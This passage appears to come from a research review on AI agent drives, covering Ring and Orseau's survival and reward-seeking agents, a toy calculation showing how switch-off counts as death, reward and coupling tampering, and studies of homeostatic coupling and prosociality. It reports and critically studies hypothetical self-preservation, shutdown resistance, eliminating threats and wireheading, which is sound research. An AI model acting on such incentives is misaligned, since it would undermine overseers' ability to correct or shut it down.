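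Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. However, their agent learns by ruling out possible worlds, and it does this fastest when its observations are hard to predict. Because it assumes every world is a fixed program, it treats random noise as an extremely complicated fact. It would resist the delusion box but might still watch the noisy television indefinitely.

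### When only survival is left

Ring and Orseau then make their agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite the agents' code. They compare these agents with a survival agent, which scores 1 for each step in which its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

A reward-seeking agent behaves in the same way. As long as it keeps its own code, it can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. In the case they analyse, the only alternative is a simple program that always sets its reward to 0. Nothing else in the world can change its reward, so it only needs to stay as it is. It still receives true information about its surroundings, which it can use to detect threats. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

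The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it has to replace what it observes with its own predictions. It can't watch for danger while doing this, and it makes prediction errors whenever it looks. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay alive, but only to keep learning.

A drive to survive can also stop an agent from exploring. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent's code for one step each time it tries a certain action. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to this outcome, it never tries the action again, so it would never learn if the action became safe or useful.

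Their argument depends on the agent continuing to earn reward. A perfect learner with Metoyer's reset action could earn 0.75 and then hold its needs at 0, but it would earn nothing after that. Living longer would not increase its return, so it would have no reason to defend itself. The cap on a homeostatic reward therefore weakens the motive for self-preservation as well as the motive for tampering. But a designer who wants survival pressure has to make staying alive worth more than dying, for example by adding a reward for each step alive, and this restores the motive for self-preservation.

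The agent then also has a reason to avoid being switched off. If the toy agent earns 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, starving after ten steps reduces its return from 100 to 9.6. Being switched off after ten steps has the same effect if it counts as death, so preventing this is worth as much to the agent as reaching the food. The toy agent can't stop a person from switching it off, but a more capable agent might.

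Scarce food can also create conflict with people. *Survival Games* tests language models' moral behaviour in a simulation where agents must compete or cooperate for food to survive, and may resort to deception or theft.

### Can vulnerability lead to care?

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that vulnerability could make agents safer. A mortal agent has to keep its future options open, and in a shared world those options depend on others. Healthy, reliable partners can help it do things it couldn't do alone, so it has a reason to protect their ability to act. They also suggest that an agent with no fixed boundary between itself and the world may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. An agent that has to live with irreversible losses should also learn to be careful about causing them.

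Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. They have not demonstrated this. An agent that protects its partners because it needs them has less reason to do so once it can manage alone or replace them, and more capable agents are more likely to be able to do either.

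Experiments show that vulnerability alone doesn't make agents help each other. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents with bodily needs didn't help a needy partner even when they could directly observe its internal state. They helped only when the researchers coupled the agents' needs, so that one agent's shortage also disturbed the other's internal state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* found the same in three simple environments. Its agents could also learn to infer a partner's needs from its outward expressions, by comparing them with how they expressed their own needs.

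A small example shows why coupling matters. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of food, its partner is 5 units short, and the agent has one unit to eat or give away. Its drive is its own squared shortage plus λ times its partner's. Eating reduces the drive by 16 − 9 = 7, and giving reduces it by λ(25 − 16) = 9λ, so the agent gives the food away only if λ is above about 0.78. If λ is 0, the agent eats the food no matter how much it knows about its partner's hunger.

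*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found a similar threshold with a different controller, which switched from eating to passing food at a coupling strength of about 0.91. In a longer task, coupled agents fetched food, carried it to their partner and handed it over, although they received no reward for the partner's welfare. Access to the partner's state had no effect without coupling. Stronger coupling didn't always save the partner when both agents' bodies used more energy.

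Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this kind of result as support, since the agents that help are those whose needs extend to others. But the experimenters extended those needs themselves by including the partner's state in the agent's own. The experiments don't show that a vulnerable agent would develop such needs without being designed to, even over a long life in which it depended on its partner.

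A coupled need is another signal that an agent could tamper with. When Sanyal switched off the coupling, the helping stopped. An agent that could switch it off itself could relieve the need caused by its partner's hunger without feeding the partner, much like using Metoyer's reset action.
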